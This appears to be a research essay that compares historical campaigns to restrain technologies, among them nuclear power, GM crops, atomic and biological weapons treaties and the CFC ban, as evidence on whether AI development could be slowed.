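Supporters of the phase-out, such as the energy economist Claudia Kemfert, argue that it made room for renewable power. The study assumes renewable output would have been the same without the phase-out, so it overstates the harm if the phase-out led Germany to build wind and solar farms faster. The government could also have closed coal plants first. Coal generation fell sharply in 2023, the year the last reactors shut, although it might have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open.

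Estimates for the whole world are much larger. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if it had kept growing and getting cheaper for decades at the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. Koomey and colleagues say that the small demonstration reactors of those years are a very poor guide to the cost of the large ones that followed, so Lang's figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

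### What delaying modified crops cost

Europe's refusal of GM crops has probably done Europeans less harm. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers lose more of their harvest to pests. Jack Heinemann and colleagues pointed out the same year that maize yields in western Europe had kept pace with those in the United States, even though western Europe grew little GM maize. European farmers also avoided some problems, such as the weeds that became resistant to the herbicide glyphosate after American farmers came to rely on it.

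Opposition to GM crops may have hurt poorer countries more than rich ones. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage. Its president called the maize poison, and officials also worried about losing exports to Europe.

The best-known case is golden rice, which scientists modified to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in approving golden rice had cost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade. They assumed the rice could have been ready in the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone disputes this, because breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew.

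Opponents caused some of the delay to golden rice. Protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. The country approved the crop for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after a challenge by farmers' groups and Greenpeace. It is fair to blame the campaign for the delay since 2021, but much harder to say how much of the earlier delay it caused.

### How long do such backlashes last?

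Several countries have recently reversed their opposition to nuclear power. Belgium decided in 2003 to close its reactors and repealed that law in 2025. Sweden promised in 1980 to have no reactors by 2010, but still runs six and plans more. Italy closed its last reactors after a referendum in 1987, and voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011. In 2025 the Italian government approved a draft law to bring it back. Climate change and the loss of Russian gas strengthened the case for reactors, and many of today's voters don't remember Chernobyl.

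On this evidence, a backlash against a technology can last 20 to 45 years and tends to weaken when doing without the technology becomes more expensive. Some may last much longer. Austria still has no nuclear power almost half a century after its referendum, and Germany is dismantling its reactors. AI Impacts sees cases like these as evidence that ordinary institutions can hold a technology back for about 50 years without a police state or economic collapse.

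The effects can also outlast the opposition. No American reactor that began construction after 1978 entered service until 2023, when the first of two new units opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The pair cost about $35 billion, partly because few American workers had ever built a reactor. The second unit was cheaper than the first, as Pielke notes. The industry can therefore relearn the skills it lost, but only if someone pays for the expensive early plants.

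## When have rival states agreed to hold back a technology?

Rival states have agreed to limit nuclear tests, ban biological weapons and phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Giving up a weapon is riskier than giving up nuclear power, which Denmark could do without worrying about its neighbours, because a rival that secretly keeps the weapon might defeat a state that gave it up. How well each agreement worked depended on what the parties gained from it and on verification, meaning how they checked that the others complied.

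### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its senior officials were willing to give them up if nobody else could build any. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a scheme drawn up by a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group doubted that inspectors could catch a government making bombs in plants it ran itself, so it proposed that a United Nations authority control all the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would then only have to find out whether anyone else was running such a plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

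Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan, made it tougher. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage and could keep making them for most of the process. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

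Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could safely go first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

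Inspections also posed a danger to the country that admitted them. Any survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them what to bomb, and several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

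The commission backed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of its causes would not have prevented it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

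Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the balance of military power had made an equal bargain easier to reach. Their account of American thinking is well supported, but historians know much less about Soviet decisions. For example, Gromyko made his remark that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb forty years later.

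### The test ban of 1963

The movement against nuclear testing began with an accident. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill and one died. About 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Scientists also detected strontium-90 from the tests in milk and in children's teeth. Bones absorb this radioactive substance much as they absorb calcium. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

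The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. The moratorium was voluntary, with no treaty or inspections, and lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union, which had been preparing in secret, resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. American officials concluded that a side that kept its laboratories ready during a pause could gain several months on one that trusted the pause to last.

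Negotiators could agree to ban nuclear tests only where they could detect cheating from outside the other country. Maurer (2018) writes that in the 1940s some people thought policing nuclear tests would require inspectors who could go anywhere at any time, or even a world government. Better sensors removed that need for tests in the open air. American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949 without entering Soviet airspace, and other instruments could detect the flash, sound or shock of a large explosion from far away.

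Underground explosions were harder to identify because the smaller ones looked like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared spying and offered two or three. In July the negotiators left out underground tests and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provided for no inspectors and let any member withdraw with three months' notice.

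Public protest helps explain why governments were willing to ban the tests that produced most of the fallout. When President John F. Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. Protest explains the timing less well, because people had been marching against testing for years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and both hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb.

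The three countries never tested in the atmosphere again, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. But the superpowers later carried out more than 1,000 underground tests, so the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. It also weakened the movement that had helped bring it about, because most people had objected to fallout more than to the arms race. Governments did not agree on a ban on all tests until 1996, and that treaty has still not taken effect.

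### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, and the wind can carry them back towards the attacker. But poorer countries might have found them a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

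The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their weapons programme. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

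In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some scientists found the Soviet story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, who had advised Nixon's government against biological weapons. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

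Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was keeping the treaty. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. Soviet scientists who thought they were in a race had an extra reason to continue their own work.

A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a small stock can quickly produce a large one. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. Much the same difficulty had defeated the Baruch Plan.

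The Biological Weapons Convention has had some value. No government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and a government that wants them must hide the work. But the clearest act of restraint was the United States' decision to give up its biological weapons, which it made before the treaty, and the Soviet Union built up the largest programme in history after signing it.

### Did the nuclear freeze campaign move Reagan?

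In December 1979 the American disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a simpler bargain, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Since their arsenals were roughly equal, neither would fall behind. Satellites and seismographs could have verified much of this, although secret production of warheads would have been harder to detect.

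The nuclear freeze campaign won broad public support in the United States unusually quickly. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that nearly a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 percent of Americans supported the freeze and 20 percent opposed it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that spring, but the Senate defeated a similar one. The Democratic Party adopted the proposal, but President Ronald Reagan won re-election in 1984 and never negotiated a freeze.

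Wittner, a historian who sympathises with the movement, argues that it succeeded anyway. He points out that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated. Shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution in 1982, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished both countries' land-based medium-range missiles.

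Reagan's aides took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, told Wittner they had feared it would undermine support in Congress for new weapons and cost Reagan votes in 1984. He led a group of officials from several departments to counter it. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, a conservative activist complains that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) also credits the campaign with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to pay for immediate production of the MX missile. But Congress had only delayed the money, and the air force later deployed 50 of the missiles.

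Reagan was under pressure from other directions too. Wittner writes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that West European leaders were already pressing the administration for missile talks in early 1981, when the American campaign was still small. Those leaders faced large protests at home, so this is evidence that protest had influence, but not that the freeze campaign did. In November 1983 some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* describes how close to disaster it seemed to a KGB officer spying for the West. Reagan was shaken when he learned of the Soviet fear. He had also privately disliked nuclear weapons for years.

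Many conservatives give the credit to Reagan's military build-up, according to The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*. They believe new American weapons persuaded Soviet leaders that they could not win the arms race. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the hardliners in Moscow.

The timing helps separate these explanations. Reagan's language softened in 1982, before Able Archer and before Gorbachev took power in March 1985, which fits the idea that he was responding to public opinion. The treaty came in 1987, when the freeze campaign had faded, and Gorbachev's willingness to compromise explains it better. Gorbachev told an American newspaper in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the ideas of antiwar movements, but he had reason to flatter its readers.

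According to *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of the historian William Knoblauch's book, Knoblauch does not think that protest forced Reagan into arms control, but he does not call the activists ineffective either. The campaign probably made Reagan talk about peace sooner and more often, though the evidence that it produced the treaties is much weaker.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful agreement concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer, told the Senate there was "no concrete evidence" for this. But Americans cut their demand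 for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most of the remaining uses of CFCs in spray cans. Giving up CFCs in spray cans was easy because there were cheap alternatives.

European governments resisted limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Sunstein (2007) says in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain especially was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large CFC producer. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. The ozone hole, as newspapers and politicians soon called it, made the problem vivid before scientists had firmly established its cause.

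A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so their positions mattered a great deal. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, after making progress on substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes at a higher price if a treaty created a market for them. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that rivals could not move production outside the treaty. ICI later saw the same opportunity. Sunstein thinks DuPont was probably also worried about its reputation, but says its reasons remain unclear.

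In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Members could not import CFCs from non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money from a fund to help them switch. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

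### Why the United States had little reason to cheat

Reagan's officials disagreed about the treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), an analysis by his own economists helped to settle the argument by showing that the cost of doing nothing far exceeded the cost to industry of a ban. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which the US Environmental Protection Agency completed after the signing, gives the fullest version of the sum. It counts costs and benefits to Americans alone, in billions of 1985 dollars:

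| | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States makes the cuts | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Most countries make the cuts | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Nearly all the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country acted. If other countries joined in, it would gain a further $2,202 billion at no extra cost.

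With the treaty in force, the United States would save at most $21 billion by breaking it. The EPA did not calculate the benefit of American cuts once every other country had made them. But if that benefit were even 2 percent of the benefit of cutting alone, or about $27 billion, breaking the treaty would cost the United States more than it saved.

If American cuts instead brought Americans only $10 billion in benefits, whatever other countries did, the United States would be $11 billion better off breaking the treaty, even though it would still want everyone else to keep it. If every country were in that position, they would all be tempted to cheat and would all end up worse off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein argues that the United States and several other rich countries did not face one over ozone and had "no incentive to defect".

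The EPA's figures depend heavily on how much weight it gives to future lives. It values each life saved at $3 million and discounts later benefits by 2 percent a year. At a 6 percent discount rate, the treaty's benefits fall from about 170 times its costs to about 12 times. If the ratio for acting alone fell in the same proportion, the benefits would still be more than four times the costs.

The United States still needed a treaty, because acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. Sunstein reports projections that the ozone layer would shrink by 50 percent by 2100 if nobody acted, 49 percent if only the United States did, and 1.2 percent under the treaty. Other countries had less to gain. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so for many poor countries the money and extra time the treaty offered mattered more than the health benefits.

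*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compares the CFC emissions that the Montreal Protocol allowed with those that countries' earlier behaviour implied, and finds that the treaty made a real difference. Some economists have suspected that countries would have made the same cuts without it, because many cut CFCs faster than it required.

Governments report their own production of CFCs, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Scientists took about six years to detect the rise, which was soon enough because ozone loss builds up slowly. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect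 the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

### When mutual restraint is stable

No court or police force can make a great power keep a treaty, so mutual restraint lasts only while each side prefers it to cheating. Wallace made the point about enforcement in 1946, when Baruch insisted on removing the Security Council veto. He said that if a country broke the agreement, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and a Security Council vote would make no difference.

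That preference depends on how long cheating can stay hidden. Suppose two rivals each gain 10 points a year while both hold back, and nothing once both are racing. A side that cheats in secret gains 25 points a year until the other finds out and starts racing too. If both hold back for 20 years, each gains 200 points. A cheat gains only 50 points if caught after two years, but 250 if caught after ten. Cheating therefore gains more than holding back if it stays hidden for more than eight years.

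If rivals gained nothing from holding back, they would have reason to cheat even if they would be caught quickly. That was part of the problem in 1946, when Stalin wanted a bomb and many Americans expected to stay ahead. In the ozone case, by contrast, the biggest producers gained so much from restraint that weak verification hardly mattered.

The calculation also changes if a cheat can win outright. Suppose three years of secret work would produce a weapon that let its owner disarm the other side, a prize worth 1,000 points. A system that catches cheats after five years would have been good enough before, but now the other side must find out early enough to respond before the three years are up. Fear can then break the agreement even if neither side wants to attack, because each may start a secret programme in case the other already has one.

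Neither superpower could have won a war by cheating on the 1963 test ban. Each had, or would soon have, enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, so a few hidden tests would not have changed the balance much. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. The Soviet Union also cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, hiding its biological weapons for almost two decades. The convention survived only because these weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, largely because the United States could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons.

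Governments can change some of these conditions. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave poor countries more reason to hold back by paying them, and better seismographs have made small underground nuclear tests much easier to identify. The Soviet Union also dropped its refusal of intrusive inspections. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Gorbachev let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and check what left the factory.

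## Which features separate the campaigns that succeeded from those that failed?

The United States and the Soviet Union both complied with the 1963 test ban, but the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, while France kept its own running. Several researchers have compared cases like these to learn what makes restraint work, usually because they want to know whether anyone could slow AI. Their conclusions depend heavily on which cases they choose.

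### Which technologies belong in the comparison?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, makes the best-known case that technologies spread whatever people do. *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, describes a "seemingly immutable law" by which almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and eventually spreads everywhere. The book's evidence is the history of general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and lead to further inventions. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* puts the number of these technologies at 24 so far, from fire to the internet, with AI and synthetic biology together making the 25th.

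Suleyman doesn't welcome this. He wants containment, which *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from the book, defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. He thinks it looks impossible but that people must find a way to achieve it.

Charlie Harrison, who also studied the protests against GM crops, argues in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) that a technology can spread in the long run and still be delayed for a long time, and that even a short pause might be vital if it gave people time to make AI safe. Harrison is replying to Suleyman, who holds that "proliferation is the default" and gives three examples of societies that tried to refuse new technology and failed in the long run: the Ottomans had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China turned away British manufactures.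 The Ottoman example is doubtful, since historians have found little evidence of a ban.

Suleyman's list is also biased, because a technology counts as general-purpose only once it has spread widely. The list can't include one that people stopped early, so the fact that all 24 spread is weak evidence about how often restraint works. His argument about incentives is stronger, because far more people have a reason to want a technology that is useful in almost every industry than to want a refrigerant or a bomb.

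Harrison's more fundamental objection is that general-purpose technologies are the wrong cases to compare with attempts to restrain AI. He would instead match cases by who is developing the technology, its commercial, military and scientific value, what ordinary people would lose without it, and why people want to stop it, including whether they fear a catastrophe. By these criteria, electricity is a poor match for AI. Harrison says individual tinkerers such as Benjamin Franklin developed it, while a handful of very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. The Luddites are a poor match too, because most people who protest for a pause in AI fear a future disaster more than the loss of their own jobs.

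Individuals made many of the early discoveries about electricity, but large companies such as General Electric did much of the work of spreading it, so the contrast with tinkerers is only half right. It's also unclear whether the difference helps or hurts a campaign. A government can find a few large companies more easily than thousands of inventors, but the companies have much more money to spend on resisting.

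RAND, an American research organisation, chose a different set of cases, comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments restricted nuclear technology tightly from the start, while the internet spread worldwide with little restriction, so a reader could find support for either side in these four cases.

### Three collections of cases

The widest survey is by Matthijs Maas, whose article for Verfassungsblog sorts cases mainly by why the technology arrived late or never. In some cases, nobody decided to hold the technology back. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Political infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme. In other cases, officials did decide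 to hold the technology back, as when a Soviet committee ended work on OGAS, an early version of the internet.

Maas also keeps a longer list of candidates, rating how strong each restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI. He calls these ratings subjective.

Maas notes that people forget technologies nobody built, which could make restraint look much rarer than it was. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 50 and dropped 50. If historians remember all 50 that were built but only ten of the others, they will count 60 cases and conclude that governments built 83 percent. People also tend to explain away the exceptions they remember by assuming that a government dropped a weapon only because it could never have worked. Maas finds that this is sometimes true, but that in a few cases officials seem to have worried about risks, treaties or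 public pressure.

He concludes from these cases that it was easier for one country to hold back alone when the technology took a long time to develop and offered no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology.

AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked at geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. According to Korzekwa, who summarised the work, challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers didn't run one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had already approved several.

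Korzekwa thinks social norms were powerful in all of these cases, especially when regulations backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would have lost its standing among doctors, which might have hurt it more than a fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful.

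Scientists have the most influence while a field is small. Few researchers published on solar geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo on the subject in 2006. Within about two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

The biggest doubt about these cases, as Korzekwa acknowledges, is whether anyone was strongly tempted to go ahead. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but they would be spread across the world, and no company could charge for most of them. It's also unclear that Pfizer would have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months sooner. The cases are good evidence that societies forgo large shared benefits, but much weaker evidence that companies forgo large profits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises a similar concern about precedents for a global halt to AI, which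 it says often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits.

Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger argues that governments can prevent innovation more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it doesn't usually re-form in another country. But once a design exists, other countries can copy it. He points out that countries building nuclear plants today still use designs from before 1970. That fits his argument, but countries may also have kept the old designs because they were good enough.

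Unlike the others, Harrison's collection includes only technologies that had faced protests or public campaigns. Besides geoengineering, nuclear power, CFCs and GM crops, he looked at fossil fuels and three campaigns against nuclear weapons, including the American freeze movement.

One of the other two was in Kazakhstan, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. A movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had already forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned there for 1989. Kazakhstan gave up its weapons by 1995, with American money and technical help. The other was in Sweden, which was capable of building a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968. Protesters had helped turn public opinion against it, but the government also thought that a small arsenal would cost too much and might draw Sweden into a war.

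Harrison concludes that geopolitical incentives don't always decide the outcome. Kazakhstan and Sweden provide only modest support for this, since both governments had reasons to think they would be safer or better off without nuclear weapons.

### How much did protest change the odds?

For each campaign, Harrison estimates how many percentage points the protests added to the probability of the outcome. He estimates 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on GM crops. For example, if the halt had a 40 percent chance without protests, it would have had a 70 to 90 percent chance with them.

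Harrison doesn't say how likely he thinks the halt was with or without the protests, although both probabilities affect how much credit the protesters deserve. The following examples use the lower estimate, a 30-point increase, and assume that protests could only have helped. If they raised the chance of a halt from 40 to 70 percent, then 30 of every 70 halts would not have happened without them, which is a 43 percent chance that the protests made the difference. If they raised it from 10 to 40 percent, the figure is 30 in 40, or 75 percent.

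Harrison's original method overstated the protesters' effect. He subtracted the probability of the outcome without protests from 100 percent, as if the outcome had been certain once people protested. He revised the article after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that something can happen without having been certain to happen.

Harrison estimates that the protest group Extinction Rebellion raised the chance of some British climate policies in 2019 by 40 to 70 percentage points, his highest estimate. A 70-point increase is possible only if those policies had at most a 30 percent chance without the protests. He estimates that protest contributed 10 to 30 points to Germany's nuclear phase-out and 30 to 60 to the cancellation of SCoPEx, the Harvard geoengineering experiment. He gives smaller effects for the stricter ozone rules of 1990, at 1 to 10 points, and Sweden's decision about nuclear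 weapons, at 1 to 15.

These figures are Harrison's judgements, most of them based on roughly two to four hours of reading per case, and he warns that he may have missed important facts. For example, he dates the letter against SCoPEx to February 2022, which is after the planned flight it helped to stop. His estimate for GM crops deserves more weight because he spent 70 to 80 hours on that history for *Go Mobilize*, but it still can't be tested, since we can't observe what would have happened in the 1990s without the protests.

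### Eleven campaigns compared

Comparing failures with successes is a better test of which features matter. The table lists eleven attempts at restraint, with a rough judgement on each feature.

| Attempt | Stage | Who had to stop | Substitute | Who gained most from continuing | Visible victims | Trigger event | Could outsiders detect it? | State rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
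| Textile machines, England, 1811–16 | In use | Many employers | Older machines and hand work | Employers | Displaced workers | None | Yes | Trade | Failed |
| Control of atomic bombs, 1946 | In use | One state, with others to follow | None | Military | Yes | Hiroshima | Only with inspectors | Intense | Failed |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | In use | Three states at first | Underground tests | Military | Yes | Bikini, 1954 | Yes | Intense | Three states stopped, 1963 to now |
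| Soviet biological weapons | In use | One state | Nuclear weapons | Military | Hidden | None | Rarely | Intense | Failed for almost two decades |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratory | Few laboratories | Other experiments | Few people yet | None | None | Yes, in open research | Little | Partial pause of about seven months |
| SCoPEx flight, Sweden | Before first test | One team | Laboratory work and models | Few people yet | None | None | Yes | Little | Cancelled in 2021, project ended in 2024 |
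| CFCs | Widely used | Few producers | Yes, some developed later | Producers, modestly | None identifiable | Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Little | Phase-out, 1987 to now |
| Nuclear power, Germany | In use | Few utilities | Coal, gas, later renewables | Utilities | Mostly abroad | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Yes | Little | Few new reactors after 1977, none running since 2023 |
| Nuclear power, France | In use | One main utility | Mostly imported fuels | The utility | Mostly abroad | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Yes | Little | Failed |
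| GM crops, Europe | New to the market | Few seed firms and food chains | Ordinary crops | Seed firms | None | Mad cow disease | Yes | Trade | No approvals 1998–2004, little planted since |
| GM crops, United States | Widely planted | Few seed firms, many farmers | Ordinary crops | Seed firms and farmers | None | None | Yes | Trade | Mostly failed |

People can stop or pause a technology before it causes a disaster, though some think otherwise. The European campaign against GM crops succeeded even though the crops had caused no disaster and mad cow disease had nothing to do with them. Scientists also paused recombinant DNA experiments before any disaster had occurred.

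A disaster alone isn't enough for a campaign to succeed. Hiroshima showed everyone what atomic bombs could do, but the Baruch Plan still failed, and France kept its reactors after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still bring up Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. These events may have changed policy, or they may just be useful examples for people who would have objected anyway.

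Visible victims are an even worse predictor of a campaign's success. The Luddites failed even though thousands of workers had lost their livelihoods, while campaigners against GM food won in Europe without a single proven case of illness caused by it.

It seems easier to stop a technology early. Opponents succeeded against both technologies in the table that were still in the laboratory or had not yet been tested outdoors, though in each case people gave up very little. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the most obvious losses from restraining AI will likewise grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on it. It suggests letting people keep using existing systems, so that they would lose less if new ones were halted. But late restraint is also possible. Germany closed reactors that had run for decades, and governments phased out CFCs after they were in millions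 of refrigerators.

Large profits don't guarantee victory for an industry. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors, which would have brought the power companies about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed the extension within a year. Mikhail Samin, in a comment on Harrison's article, objects that none of these campaigns faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replies that what matters is how much companies actually spend, and that biotechnology firms spent heavily too, including over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But the campaign against GM crops mostly failed in the United States, so this spending is weak evidence that protesters can beat a well-funded lobby.

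Intense rivalry between states makes restraint harder but not impossible. Of the three attempts that faced it, only the test ban succeeded. It was also the only one in which each side could detect cheating from outside the other's territory, and it let the two superpowers continue testing underground. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have left the United States ahead if the process had stopped halfway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that one study drew a similar lesson for AI, that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

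Every campaign in the table that succeeded, even partly, had three things in common: only a small number of organisations had to stop, they or their customers had an alternative, and outsiders could usually tell whether they had stopped. These features did not guarantee success, since opponents of nuclear power in France had all three and lost.

The French and German entries are almost the same, although France had less coal of its own. The two countries differed most in their politics, because German opponents had far more chances to obstruct a reactor and later had allies in the national government. Harrison likewise thinks sympathetic politicians in several European governments helped the campaign against GM crops. A technology's features can therefore show where a campaign has a chance, but predicting the result also requires knowing who has the power to block the technology.

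### Why a table like this can't settle the question

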